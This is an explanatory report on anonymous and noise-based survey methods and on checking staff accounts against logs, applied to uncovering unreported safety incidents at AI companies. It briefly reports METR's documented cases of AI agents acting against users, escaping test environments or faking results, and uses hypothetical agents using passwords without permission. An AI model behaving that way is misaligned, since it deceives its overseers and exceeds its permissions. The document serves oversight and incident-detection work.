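Suppose a company sends its survey to 1,000 employees and 600 reply. Thirty of them, or 5%, say they saw a particular kind of incident. The share of all staff who saw one could be higher or lower, because nobody knows what the other 400 would have said.

Even if every respondent was honest, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. It is 3% (30/1,000) if none of the 400 people who did not answer saw an incident, and 43% (430/1,000) if all of them did. In general, if a share *r* of staff answer and a share *p* of those say yes, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *r*, the share who did not answer, so surveying a larger company at the same response rate would not narrow it.

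| Staff who answer | Respondents who say yes | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 43% |
| 80% | 5% | 4% | 24% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 9.75% |

The upper limit of 43% is very unlikely, since it would mean that everyone who didn't respond had seen an incident. But people who saw one could well be less willing to answer, especially if they were involved or didn't trust the promise of anonymity. They could also be more willing, because they finally had a chance to report it. An investigator can narrow the range by making an explicit assumption. For example, if nonrespondents were between a third and three times as likely as respondents to have seen an incident, the true share would be between about 3.7% and 9%.

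Collecting more answers is better than assuming what the missing ones would be. An outside researcher can choose 100 of the 1,000 employees at random before the survey starts, give them a separate link, and put most of the effort into getting their answers, for example by explaining the protections in person and arranging time during the working day. Following up only with people who haven't replied would require knowing who they are, which an anonymous survey shouldn't reveal. If 95 of the 100 answer and nine say yes, then between 9% and 14% of the group saw an incident. Chance in the selection could shift either limit by around six points, but the result would still be much more informative than a range of 3% to 43%.

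## Survey methods that hide individual answers

A survey can lose its anonymity even if the people running it keep their word. A respondent's writing style may identify them, or a court may demand the records. A company can also expose someone by acting on what it learns. If one person on a team of six reports that the manager dismisses alerts, and the company sends the manager on a training course a week later, the manager will wonder which of the six complained. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, count this kind of action as a leak and argue that leaks are inevitable even in a well-run organisation.

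Adding random noise to survey answers protects employees even if the records leak. Chance decides some of the answers, so anyone who obtains the records can't tell whether a particular "yes" came from the employee or from chance. The people running the survey can still estimate how many employees meant "yes" because they know how often chance produces one.

Four main survey methods hide individual answers, all designed for yes-or-no questions. This section compares them using a hypothetical company that asks 500 staff, "Since October 1, have you seen a colleague dismiss an alert without opening it?" The true share who have is 7.5%, but the company doesn't know this.

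### Randomised response

Stanley Warner, a statistician, proposed *randomised response* in 1965. In a common version, each employee rolls a die in private before answering. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 must say "yes", and everyone else answers honestly.

A third of staff therefore say "yes" because of the die. Among the other two thirds, the true share, *t*, say "yes" because they saw something. The total share of "yes" answers is *y* = 1/3 + (2/3)*t*, so the estimate of *t* is (*y* − 1/3) / (2/3). If 38.3% of staff say "yes", the estimate is (0.383 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 7.5%.

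This method is unreliable when people don't follow the die. An engineer who saw nothing but rolls a 1 has to tell the company that a colleague dismissed an alert, and may prefer to say "no". Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which respondents often disobeyed such instructions. If only 15% of the people whose roll required a "yes" said "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers would fall to 33.3%, and the estimate would fall from 7.5% to zero.

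### The crosswise model

The *crosswise model* replaces the die with a harmless second question, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. The respondent says only whether their answers to the two questions are the same or different. Neither option sounds like an admission, so a nervous respondent has no obviously safe choice. The company must not be able to look up the answer to the harmless question, which rules out asking about employees' own birthdays.

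If *q* is the share of people whose answer to the harmless question is "yes", the share who should report "same" is *s* = *tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*). Rearranging gives *t* = (*s* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1). About one in six people were born in January or February, so *q* is about 0.167. If 78.3% of staff say "same", the estimate of *t* is (0.783 + 0.167 − 1) / (0.333 − 1), or 7.5%. The harmless question can't be one that half of people would answer "yes" to, because then 2*q* − 1 would be zero and *t* couldn't be estimated.

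### The list experiment

In a *list experiment*, employees report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The company randomly splits staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked past midnight" and "I reviewed another team's code". The other sees the same four plus "I saw a colleague dismiss an alert without opening it".

The estimate is the average count for the longer list minus the average count for the shorter one. If the averages are 1.675 and 1.600, the difference is 0.075, so about 7.5% of staff saw an alert dismissed. Someone who answers "five" has admitted to all of the statements, so the harmless ones should include something almost nobody has done.

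*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a list experiment with 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. The list and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. Staff at an AI company might similarly be readier to admit to seeing an alert than to ignoring it.

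### The garbled survey

In a *garbled survey*, employees answer the question directly. The software then changes some "no" answers to "yes" before storing them, and leaves every "yes" unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues call this "hard garbling" because respondents can't opt out of the garbling.

If a share *t* of staff answer "yes" and the software changes each "no" to "yes" with probability *p*, the share recorded as "yes" is *y* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*p*. The estimate is therefore *t* = (*y* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the company's records show a "yes" for 26% of the 500 staff. The estimated share who answered "yes" is (0.26 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 7.5%.

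The noise makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*) / (1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of people who answered. In this example, it is about 2.5 percentage points, so the company could be fairly confident that the true share was between 3% and 12%.

A manager who obtained the records would learn little from a "yes" next to an engineer's name. Only 7.5 of the 26 percentage points are true answers, so a recorded "yes" is true 29% of the time. But that is still higher than the 7.5% chance for an employee picked at random, and a vindictive manager may act without proof. The protection also weakens as more staff know about an incident. If 30% of staff had seen alerts dismissed, 44% would have a "yes" on record, and 68% of those would be true.

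Repeating a garbled survey can undo its protection. If the company can link one person's answers across rounds and uses fresh noise each time, there is only a 0.8% chance that the software will turn an honest "no" into "yes" three times in a row. Three recorded "yes" answers would then be strong evidence that the person did answer "yes". Asking about the same event three times in one survey causes the same problem. It is safer to ask about each event only once and make it impossible to link a person's answers across rounds.

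### Choosing exactly how many answers to change

The software can reduce the noise by fixing the number of automatic "yes" answers. Before the survey, it picks exactly 100 of the 500 employees at random and records all of them as "yes", rather than making a separate random draw for each employee. Boudreau and colleagues call this *blocked* garbling. The company then knows that there are 100 automatic "yes" answers, whereas separate draws might have produced 85 or 115, and the standard error falls from 2.5 points to about 1.3.

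The table compares the methods in the 500-person company, assuming that half of the employees who saw an alert dismissed would not say so if asked directly. For the other methods, the generous assumption is that everyone answers honestly and follows the instructions.

| Method | Expected result | Standard error, in points | Chance that a recorded admission is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, half stay silent | 3.75% | 0.85 | 100% |
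| Randomised response with a die | 7.5% | 3.3 | 20% |
| Crosswise model | 7.5% | 2.8 | 29% (for "different") |
| List experiment, 250 people per group | 7.5% | 9 | Depends on the count |
| Garbled survey | 7.5% | 2.5 | 29% |
| Garbled survey, blocked | 7.5% | 1.3 | 29% |

The direct question gives the most precise result, but the result is wrong. A company that used it would probably conclude that between 2% and 5.5% of staff had seen an alert dismissed, a range that doesn't include the truth. The list experiment is right on average but of no practical use here, because its standard error is larger than the share it is trying to measure. (The 9 points assume that the counts have a standard deviation of 1, which is fairly typical.)

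Garbling is worth the added noise only if enough people would otherwise stay silent. In this example, an ordinary garbled survey is typically more accurate than a direct question if fewer than about 70% of those who know would answer the direct question honestly. For a blocked survey, the threshold is about 90%. In Ong and Weiss's experiment, just over 70% of the students who had cheated admitted it when promised anonymity, but far fewer did when promised confidentiality. Garbling would therefore help most where staff aren't promised anonymity or don't believe the promise.

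### Harassment at a Bangladeshi garment maker

Boudreau and colleagues ran the best test of a garbled survey in a real workplace. To learn how managers treated workers, they worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that employs more than 25,000 people. A university institute phoned workers from two of the manufacturer's factories outside working hours. It tried to recruit 3,578 people and interviewed 2,245 (63%). The callers couldn't reach most of the others.

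The interviewers asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Each question came with a list of examples, and a worker could say "yes" without saying which had happened. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or a garbled one, in which the system automatically recorded two of every ten answers as "yes". Interviewers explained the system beforehand and checked that workers understood it.

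The experiment also tested two simpler ways to make people more willing to talk. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Teams with at least one report | Of those, teams with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) | 72% | 17% |
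| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) | 25% | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) | 40% | 8% |

The increases are several times larger than chance would usually produce. Neither of the cheaper methods had a clear effect on its own. The small talk may even have discouraged men from reporting, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, though the estimates for men are imprecise. Garbling raised men's reports of threats by 12 percentage points and women's by about 3.

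The company's own complaint channels would have missed most of the threats and harassment. Using the combined answers of everyone who got the garbled questions, the researchers estimate that supervisors had threatened 13.5% of workers, physically harassed 5.7% and sexually harassed 7.7%. Some of the workers who said they had been harassed when asked directly had also reported it internally. Going by their answers, the company would have heard from 3.7%, 1.0% and 1.9% of workers respectively.

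The last two columns of the table come from the workers the researchers could match to a team. The researchers knew how many automatic answers each team had received, so they could estimate how many of its members had meant "yes". The problem was widespread, so firing the few worst supervisors would not have solved it. Most teams with any report had only one, which suggests that a rule requiring two complaints before the company acts would miss most cases.

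That second conclusion may overstate how alone the victims were, because the estimates in the table rest on an average of seven workers per team, and the teams had about 53 members. If supervisors had sexually harassed 7.7% of a typical team, there would be about four victims, and a sample of seven would often include only one of them. An AI company that surveyed a few people from each large team would have the same problem.

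The researchers ran several checks on whether garbling itself caused the increase. About 9% of workers in the garbled group got at least one comprehension question wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points. They also asked everyone, without garbling, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just heard the explanation of garbling were no more likely to say "yes", so the explanation hadn't made them more trusting in general.

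But the explanation of garbling also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem, and the researchers acknowledge that this reassurance may have contributed to the effect. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger trial they designed to find out. It would compare direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20% among 5,377 workers, with reassurances kept as similar as possible. If 1% worked as well as 20%, a company could protect its staff with much less noise. The 2025 plan reports that the main effect had already appeared again in a community survey and a pilot. The trial's registry entry (Boudreau, 2026) gave no results when last updated in January.

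The setting is very different from an AI company. These workers averaged under seven years of schooling and were describing what a supervisor had done to them, whereas an engineer would be describing a colleague's mistake or their own. But people in both settings can fear that an answer will get back to someone with power over their job.

### Why it matters who adds the noise

*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) uses game theory to compare the methods when people fear retaliation. Its model predicts that randomised response will work no better than a direct question. If managers punish people who say "yes", everyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 is better off ignoring the die. Once managers realise this, they will assume that anyone who still says "yes" means it, so the die no longer protects anyone.

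A garbled survey should not unravel like this, since the software keeps producing "yes" answers even if every employee says "no".

Chassang and Zehnder tested the theory in 2015 in laboratory games at the University of Lausanne, with 720 students over 36 sessions. As predicted, garbling got more information out of participants than direct questions did. Randomised response also worked much better than the theory predicted, which suggests that people don't immediately see the advantage of ignoring the die. But participants' behaviour moved towards the predictions when they could learn from others' experience.

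Randomised response therefore suits a single survey better than a quarterly one, which would give staff time to compare notes. Chassang and Zehnder's 2019 working paper likewise concluded that organisations can't use it systematically.

Some participants in the experiments also made false accusations, which slightly but persistently distorted the results. Garbling makes it safer to lie as well as to tell the truth. In the 500-person company, five people with a grudge could raise the estimate by a percentage point.

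### Is the bias large enough to justify the noise?

Blair and colleagues doubt that researchers need these methods as often as they use them. They compared each of 264 list experiments, mostly on political topics, with a direct question. Where researchers had expected people to hide something, direct questions gave estimates only 3.5 percentage points lower on average, according to the corrected figure in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The gap was larger for some topics, such as selling one's vote (8.4 points).

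A list experiment removes this bias but adds a great deal of noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 respondents, its variance is about 14 times that of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is more accurate only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. They judged that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have done better.

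This is a convincing case against list experiments at most AI companies, but a weaker one against garbled surveys. In the 500-person example, silence creates a bias of 3.75 points, close to Blair and colleagues' average. A list experiment would be a poor way to remove that bias because its typical error is 9 points, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary garbled survey. When an event is rare, a bias of a few points can also be large relative to the true share, and here it is half.

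The average may also be a poor predictor of what employees do. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only if they have an audience in mind, such as an employer, think that audience could learn their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences if they give another. A survey about dismissed alerts could easily meet all four conditions, while one about working hours at a relaxed company might meet none. In Bangladesh, direct questions detected about two thirds of the threats that garbling revealed, but only about a third of the physical and sexual harassment.

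Blair and colleagues also suggest cheaper changes that reduce bias without adding noise, such as letting people fill in the form without an interviewer. An AI company should try these changes first.

### People who admit to things that never happened

Researchers have often judged these methods by whether they produce more admissions than a direct question. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, showed that this standard can be misleading. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about their health, using either direct questions or the crosswise model. One question was about receiving a donated organ, and another was about having Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Almost nobody in the group could have experienced either.

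When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received an organ, and two of 547 said they had had Chagas disease. The crosswise model estimated these shares at 8% and 5%. Its estimate of heavy drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the one from direct questioning, which earlier researchers would have taken as a sign that people were answering more honestly.

Careless answers could explain much of this. Someone who picks "same" or "different" at random counts, on average, as half a "yes". If 10% of respondents did so, the estimated rate of Chagas disease would be 5% even in a group where nobody had it. Höglinger and Diekmann found some signs that people had rushed through the instructions, but no single cause accounted for all the false positives.

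An error of 5 to 8 points could double the estimate in a survey about dismissed alerts, where the true share is 7.5%. Any company that uses the crosswise model should therefore include a question about something that can't have happened, such as an alert from a monitoring tool it has never installed. If 6% of staff appear to have seen one, the other results are of little use.

Respondents to a garbled survey just answer "yes" or "no", so this kind of confusion is less likely, but it could still happen. The larger Bangladeshi trial checks for it by asking workers, either directly or with garbling, about fatal accidents at their company and comparing the answers with newspaper reports.

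### Trusting the software

A garbled survey protects people only if the software does what the company says it does. An engineer at an AI company would know how easily the system could log the original answers, and might suspect that it does. With randomised response, the respondent can roll a die and see that nobody else knows the result. Boudreau and colleagues accept that randomised response may be the better choice for a one-off survey by an organisation that respondents have no reason to trust.

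Even in Bangladesh, workers had to place some trust in the interviewers, who heard their real answers. Garbling protected workers against anyone who later obtained the records. One interviewer also failed to follow the procedure for entering the coded answers, so the researchers had to discard 101 interviews. An online form would avoid both problems.

An AI company can make the system more believable by having an outside organisation run it on its own servers and publish the code. The company can also let staff try a practice question, answering "no" 50 times and checking that the system records about ten of those answers as "yes". This helps people understand what garbling does, but it doesn't prove that the real survey works the same way. Safely Report's *Garbling* describes existing software that supports both ordinary and blocked garbling, so a company would not have to write its own.

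Some employees may object to the garbling because a person who honestly says "no" has a one in five chance of having a "yes" on their record. A manager who doesn't understand the method might hold that "yes" against them. Everyone who could see the records, including senior managers, needs to know how they were produced.

### Small teams

Many AI teams have ten people or fewer, which is too few for ordinary garbling to give a useful estimate. With ten respondents and the same numbers as before, the standard error is about 17 points. If all five members of a team answer "no", there is a 33% chance that the software changes none of their answers.

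Blocked garbling within each team solves part of the problem. If the software always picks two people in a team of ten to record as "yes", and the records show three "yes" answers, at least one person must have actually answered "yes". The company then knows that something happened in that team, but the manager also knows that at least one of the three named people reported it. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that blocking offers less protection if the records leak.

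A company could store the answers without names and publish only totals for the whole company or for groups of at least a few hundred people, but then it couldn't spot an individual bad team. The study in Bangladesh could still provide information about teams because it covered 112 of them and reported only overall patterns, such as the share of teams with at least one victim. A company with eight teams has too few to use this approach.

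### When each method is worth using

A direct anonymous question is the best choice if staff trust the survey or a team is too small for noise to average out. A garbled survey makes sense when a company has at least several hundred staff, people have good reason to fear the question, and there is an outside organisation they are willing to believe. Of the four methods, the garbled survey is the most promising for AI companies, particularly for surveys they plan to repeat.

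Randomised response is more useful for a single large survey in which staff don't trust whoever runs the software. The crosswise model suits the same situation if people are likely to disobey instructions based on a die roll, but it needs a check for false positives. List experiments need thousands of respondents unless the bias is very large, and most AI companies don't employ enough people.

There seems to be no public record of an AI company using any of these methods to ask its staff about safety incidents. Anthropic's surveys about its models' abilities asked researchers directly, and the company could follow up with individual respondents about their answers.

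Adding noise to the answers makes that kind of follow-up impossible. In Bangladesh, the researchers asked workers who had disclosed harassment when asked directly whether they had also reported it to the company. They couldn't ask this in the garbled group, because they didn't know whose "yes" was real. An AI company would likewise learn that about 38 of its 500 staff had seen a colleague dismiss an alert, but not which alert, when, or why. To find out, it would have to give every respondent, whatever their answer, a confidential way to say more.

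## Checking answers and judging what silence means

By the end of an inquiry, an investigator may have notes from 20 interviews, the totals from a survey, and several months of logs, tickets and messages. These seldom agree completely. A log may show an alert that nobody mentioned, or an engineer may describe an argument that does not appear in any message. Sometimes staff report no incidents, and the investigator has to decide how strongly that suggests there were none.

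### Comparing accounts with records

An investigator can start with a simple timeline that has a row for each event and a column for each source: logs, tickets, messages, interviews, survey answers, and reports from outsiders such as customers. They can then pick alerts from the logs and check whether the people on duty mentioned them. They can also take statements that should have left a trace, such as "I told infrastructure that night", and look for the message.

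| Disagreement | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows an event that nobody mentioned | Nobody noticed it, it seemed routine, or staff withheld it | Show the entry to the people on duty and ask what they made of it |
| An engineer describes an event that isn't in the records | It happened out loud, the date is wrong, or the search missed some records | Widen the search and ask who else was there |
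| A ticket says "resolved" but an engineer says the problem continued | Someone closed the ticket to clear a backlog, or the fix failed | Check the log for the same behaviour after that date |
| An outsider reports an event that staff deny | Staff never heard about it, don't count it as an incident, or are hiding it | Ask the outsider for times and evidence, then search the logs for them |

Neither records nor memories are always right, so if the investigator can't settle a disagreement, the report should give both versions.

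An interviewee can truthfully deny knowing about a problem that company emails document. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* compared what executives told committee staff with Boeing's internal messages. In March 2017, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote to a colleague that Boeing would not allow any regulator to require simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. He later boasted of talking airlines out of such training. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, two former executives on the MAX programme, said in interviews that they hadn't known about these messages or the pressure on airlines.

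Neither man supervised Forkner, so his emails about his own actions don't show what they knew. Boeing gave his team an award in 2016 after the regulator provisionally approved training without a simulator. The award suggests the company valued the result, but the two executives could still have been unaware of his methods. To test their denials, an investigator would need messages they sent or received, or accounts from people who worked with both them and Forkner.

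Another conflict in the same report should be easier to settle. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, warned Boeing in 2018 that its production schedule was endangering safety. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told Congress that the company had looked into Pierson's concerns and sent him information about them. Pierson says it never did. If Boeing sent him anything, there should be a letter or an email.

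### Boeing's 2016 survey on undue pressure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check and approve the company's designs on the regulator's behalf. In November 2016, while the MAX was being certified, Boeing asked these employees about undue pressure. More than 520 responded, and 39% believed they had experienced it. Of those, 80% reported more than one such situation.

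*Chairs DeFazio, Larsen Send Letter to Colleagues* also reports that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. When members of Congress asked Muilenburg about the survey in 2019, he stressed that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. If the two percentages cover the same people, at least 26% knew how to report it and worried about doing so. An AI company could similarly announce that nearly all its staff know about its safety hotline, but that would be little evidence of whether they would use it.

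Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reported that an individual gave Congress the results of an internal Boeing survey, which Boeing had not included in the documents it formally handed over. Investigators should therefore ask a company for a list of every staff survey it has run on safety, and ask employees whether they remember any others.

Emails that emerged later show that in June 2016, five months before the survey, Boeing engineers had questioned what would happen if a faulty sensor sent wrong data to the MAX's new flight-control software, and whether pilots would struggle if the software activated repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the Lion Air crash in 2018. The House Transportation Committee found that colleagues had largely dismissed these concerns or not dealt with them adequately.

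Boeing's chief engineer testified in 2019 that the company trained managers in how to treat the employees who acted for the FAA, and that the agency had audited and agreed with the company's actions. But in June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure on these employees, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency's Employee Survey Records* (2020).

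In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA reported on Boeing after examining more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against staff acting for the agency, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. Interviewees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. As quoted by The Air Current, the panel concluded that its sources "did not provide objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's description of its own priorities.

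The 2016 survey gave Boeing good reason to doubt that a lack of complaints meant there were no problems. The sensible response would have been to look for problems in places that didn't depend on anyone complaining, including engineers' emails. Nobody could have found the software problem from the survey itself, because it asked about pressure and covered staff working on a range of airliners. The survey also doesn't prove that pressure led anyone to dismiss the engineers' warnings.

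### Harm that hospital reporting systems missed

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) measured how much an internal reporting system can miss by starting with known harms. Nurses and doctors had reviewed the records of 780 randomly chosen Medicare patients (Medicare is public insurance mainly for older people) who left hospital in October 2008, and identified 302 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general then described each case to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it.

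HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that all 189 hospitals that replied had an incident reporting system. Those systems had captured 40 (14%) of the 293 harms the hospitals replied about. Staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious harms, which caused death or permanent disability.

Reporting varied widely by type of event. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 harms related to catheters, which are common. Hospital administrators thought that staff probably hadn't seen 62% of all the harms as reportable, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Even if staff had reported all of those, the systems would have captured only 38% of harms.

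This suggests that better definitions might have helped hospitals more than greater candour. But the explanations came from administrators about two years later, not from the staff who had stayed silent. An administrator could assume that a nurse who kept quiet for fear of blame hadn't thought the event worth reporting. The hospitals may also have failed to find or share some reports, so the true proportion captured could be higher than 14%.

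This figure is closer to what an AI company would get by relying on its incident tickets. It isn't a disclosure rate either, because nobody had asked the staff about these harms and some may not have known about them. Every one of these hospitals had a reporting system, so an auditor who confirms that such a company has one learns very little about how many incidents the system captures.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals often missed harms because they defined harm too narrowly. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harms (35%) and missed 49%, and that the rest were unclear. Reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring had flagged most of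 the 94. The increase from 14% to 35% therefore suggests that hospitals find more harms when they don't wait for reports, but it doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report.

Reports to outside authorities were an even weaker check. An estimated 12% of the 2008 harms met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1% of the harms to the states, according to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting*. Most of the missing reports concerned harms that the hospitals' own systems had never identified. An AI company likewise can't tell California about an incident that staff never mentioned, so a lack of reports under SB 53 doesn't independently confirm that its staff have no incidents to report.

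### Estimating the incidents nobody found

Two incomplete searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a survey of an AI company's staff finds 12 incidents and a separate review of its logs finds 20, with 6 appearing in both. Together they have found 12 + 20 − 6 = 26 incidents. The log review found 6 of the 12 incidents that staff described, or half. If it found half of all incidents, the total is 20 / 0.5 = 40, so about 14 remain unfound.

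In general, the estimated total is *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each search and *m* is the number found by both. This tends to be too high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use the Chapman correction, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, which here gives 13 × 21 / 7 − 1, or 38. Chance alone could easily move the estimate by 15 in either direction, although the total can't be lower than the 26 already found.

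The method assumes that an incident reported in the survey is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs, which is often wrong. An agent that crashes a server will set off alerts and prompt employees to talk about it, while one that reads a file it shouldn't may do neither. In the following example there are 70 incidents, but the two searches produce the same counts as before.

| Kind of incident | True number | In the survey | In the log review | Expected in both |
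|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 10 | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) | 4.8 |
| Quiet | 60 | 6 (10%) | 12 (20%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 70 | 12 | 20 | 6 |

The estimate is still 40, so it misses 30 incidents, nearly all of them quiet. Conspicuous incidents make up most of the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. This also happens if one search influences the other, for instance if the log reviewers read the survey answers before deciding where to look. The two teams should work separately and compare lists only at the end.

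The estimate can also be too high. If staff mostly describe conversations, such as a manager brushing off a warning, and the log review mostly finds agents' actions, the overlap will be small even if both searches are thorough. Comparing only one kind of event that could appear in both sources, such as agents using passwords without permission, reduces this problem.

Anonymous answers are hard to match with log entries. "An agent used a password it shouldn't have, some time in October" might fit three entries or none, and the investigator can't ask the respondent which incident they meant. Small matching errors can change the estimate a lot. If the investigator misses two of the six true matches, the simple estimate rises from 40 to 60, and if they add two false ones, it falls to 30. A garbled survey can't be used for matching because nobody knows which answers are real.

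The survey can ask for the month and the type of system involved, which helps with matching without identifying many people. Ideally, an outside researcher does the matching, so that the company never sees the individual answers. If the second source is the company's incident tickets, the survey can ask whether anyone filed one, though some respondents won't know. If staff say that someone filed a ticket for 6 of the 12 incidents, the tickets capture about half, and the investigator can estimate the total without matching anything.

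Given these problems, a company with these results should say that it found 26 incidents and that the true number is probably 40 or more.

### What it means to hear nothing

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a team is withholding a serious incident. The investigator interviews some of the team's members, and none of them mentions one. How much should the investigator lower the 30% estimate?

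What silence means depends on how likely the inquiry was to hear about an incident if one had happened. In the earlier example, where three people on a 40-person team knew about an incident, that chance was 33% with ten interviews and a 50% disclosure rate, and 79% with 20 interviews and an 80% disclosure rate.

If 300 of 1,000 such teams were withholding an incident and the other 700 had nothing to withhold, the smaller inquiry would uncover the incident in 99 of the 300 teams and miss it in 201. It would also find nothing in the other 700, assuming that nobody invents an incident. So of the 901 teams where it found nothing, 201, or 22%, would be withholding something. The larger inquiry would miss the incident in only 63 teams, which is 8% of the 763 where it found nothing.

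If the chance that an incident exists is initially *p*, and the chance of hearing about it if it does is *h*, then the chance that it exists after hearing nothing is *p*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ph*). The table also includes the earlier figure of 18%, for ten interviews at a disclosure rate of 25%.

| Starting chance of a withheld incident | After silence, if *h* is 18% | If *h* is 33% | If *h* is 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
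| 10% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 50% | 24% |

The starting probability that the team is withholding a serious incident is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. An executive might say 10% and a critic 60%. A weak inquiry that finds nothing gives neither much reason to change their estimate, so they will probably still disagree afterwards. If the stronger inquiry finds nothing, even the critic should think it unlikely that the team is withholding a serious incident.

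The disclosure rate is the least reliable input. An investigator knows how many interviews took place and can use access records to estimate how many people could have known about the incident. But the disclosure rate is often a guess, because people who are hiding something don't say so. If the true rate in the larger inquiry was 25% rather than 80%, its chance of hearing about the incident falls from 79% to 33%. Silence then lowers the probability that an incident happened from 30% to 22%, no further than in the smaller inquiry, which had half as many interviews.

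Interviewing the same people again adds less evidence than it seems to. Someone who hid an incident from one interviewer will probably hide it from the next, so the investigator can't multiply the two probabilities of silence as if they were independent. An anonymous survey or a log search is a more useful second check because it misses incidents for different reasons.

### Testing with incidents already known

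An investigator can partly test whether employees disclose what they know by using incidents already in the records. Before the interviews, they choose several incidents and list the people who clearly knew about each one, such as whoever acknowledged the alert or replied in the message thread. In the interviews, they first ask a broad question that covers these incidents, such as "Which times this spring did an agent do something its task didn't allow?", and count how many of the listed people mention the incident they knew about. They show the record only after this, and ask those who left the incident out why they did.

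If six of ten people mention it, the estimated disclosure rate is 60%. With 20 interviews in the same 40-person team, the chance of hearing about a withheld incident would be 66%, and silence would lower the probability of such an incident from 30% to 13%. Because the test includes only ten people, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 83%. That puts the final probability between 8% and 21%, which is still much more precise than a guess made without the test.

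The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Well-known cases like these are a poor test of candour, because an employee discloses nothing new by mentioning something that was in the news. They are more useful for finding out whether the company has the same problem as the hospitals, where people did not recognise what counted as an incident. The investigator can describe a few cases and ask staff which ones they would have reported.

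Incidents that are recorded in the log but known to only a few people are a better test of candour. Even then, staff may suspect that the investigator has seen the log and be more forthcoming than they would be about a conversation that left no record. The measured reporting rate is therefore probably too high for incidents that someone has kept out of the records. It could be too low if the chosen incidents were so minor that people forgot them, so they should be about as serious as the ones the inquiry is looking for.

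The test can seem like a trap. Investigators can make it fairer by telling staff at the start that they have records and will compare them with the interviews. This may also raise the disclosure rate, which is fine as long as everyone gets the same explanation, since the investigators want to know how candid people were in this inquiry.

An anonymous survey can include a similar test. Suppose records show that 40 employees opened a message about an agent's escape, and 60% of staff answer the survey. About 24 of the 40 should be among the respondents. If 18 respondents say they knew of an escape that month, the disclosure rate is about 75%. This calculation assumes that the 40 were as likely to respond as everyone else, and that nobody else had heard about the escape.

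### Reading "We interviewed staff and found no incidents"

Readers outside a company usually see only the conclusion of an inquiry. The following questions help them judge how likely the inquiry was to uncover an incident if there was one. If a published report leaves most of them unanswered, a reader who initially put the chance of an incident at 30% has little reason to lower that estimate much.

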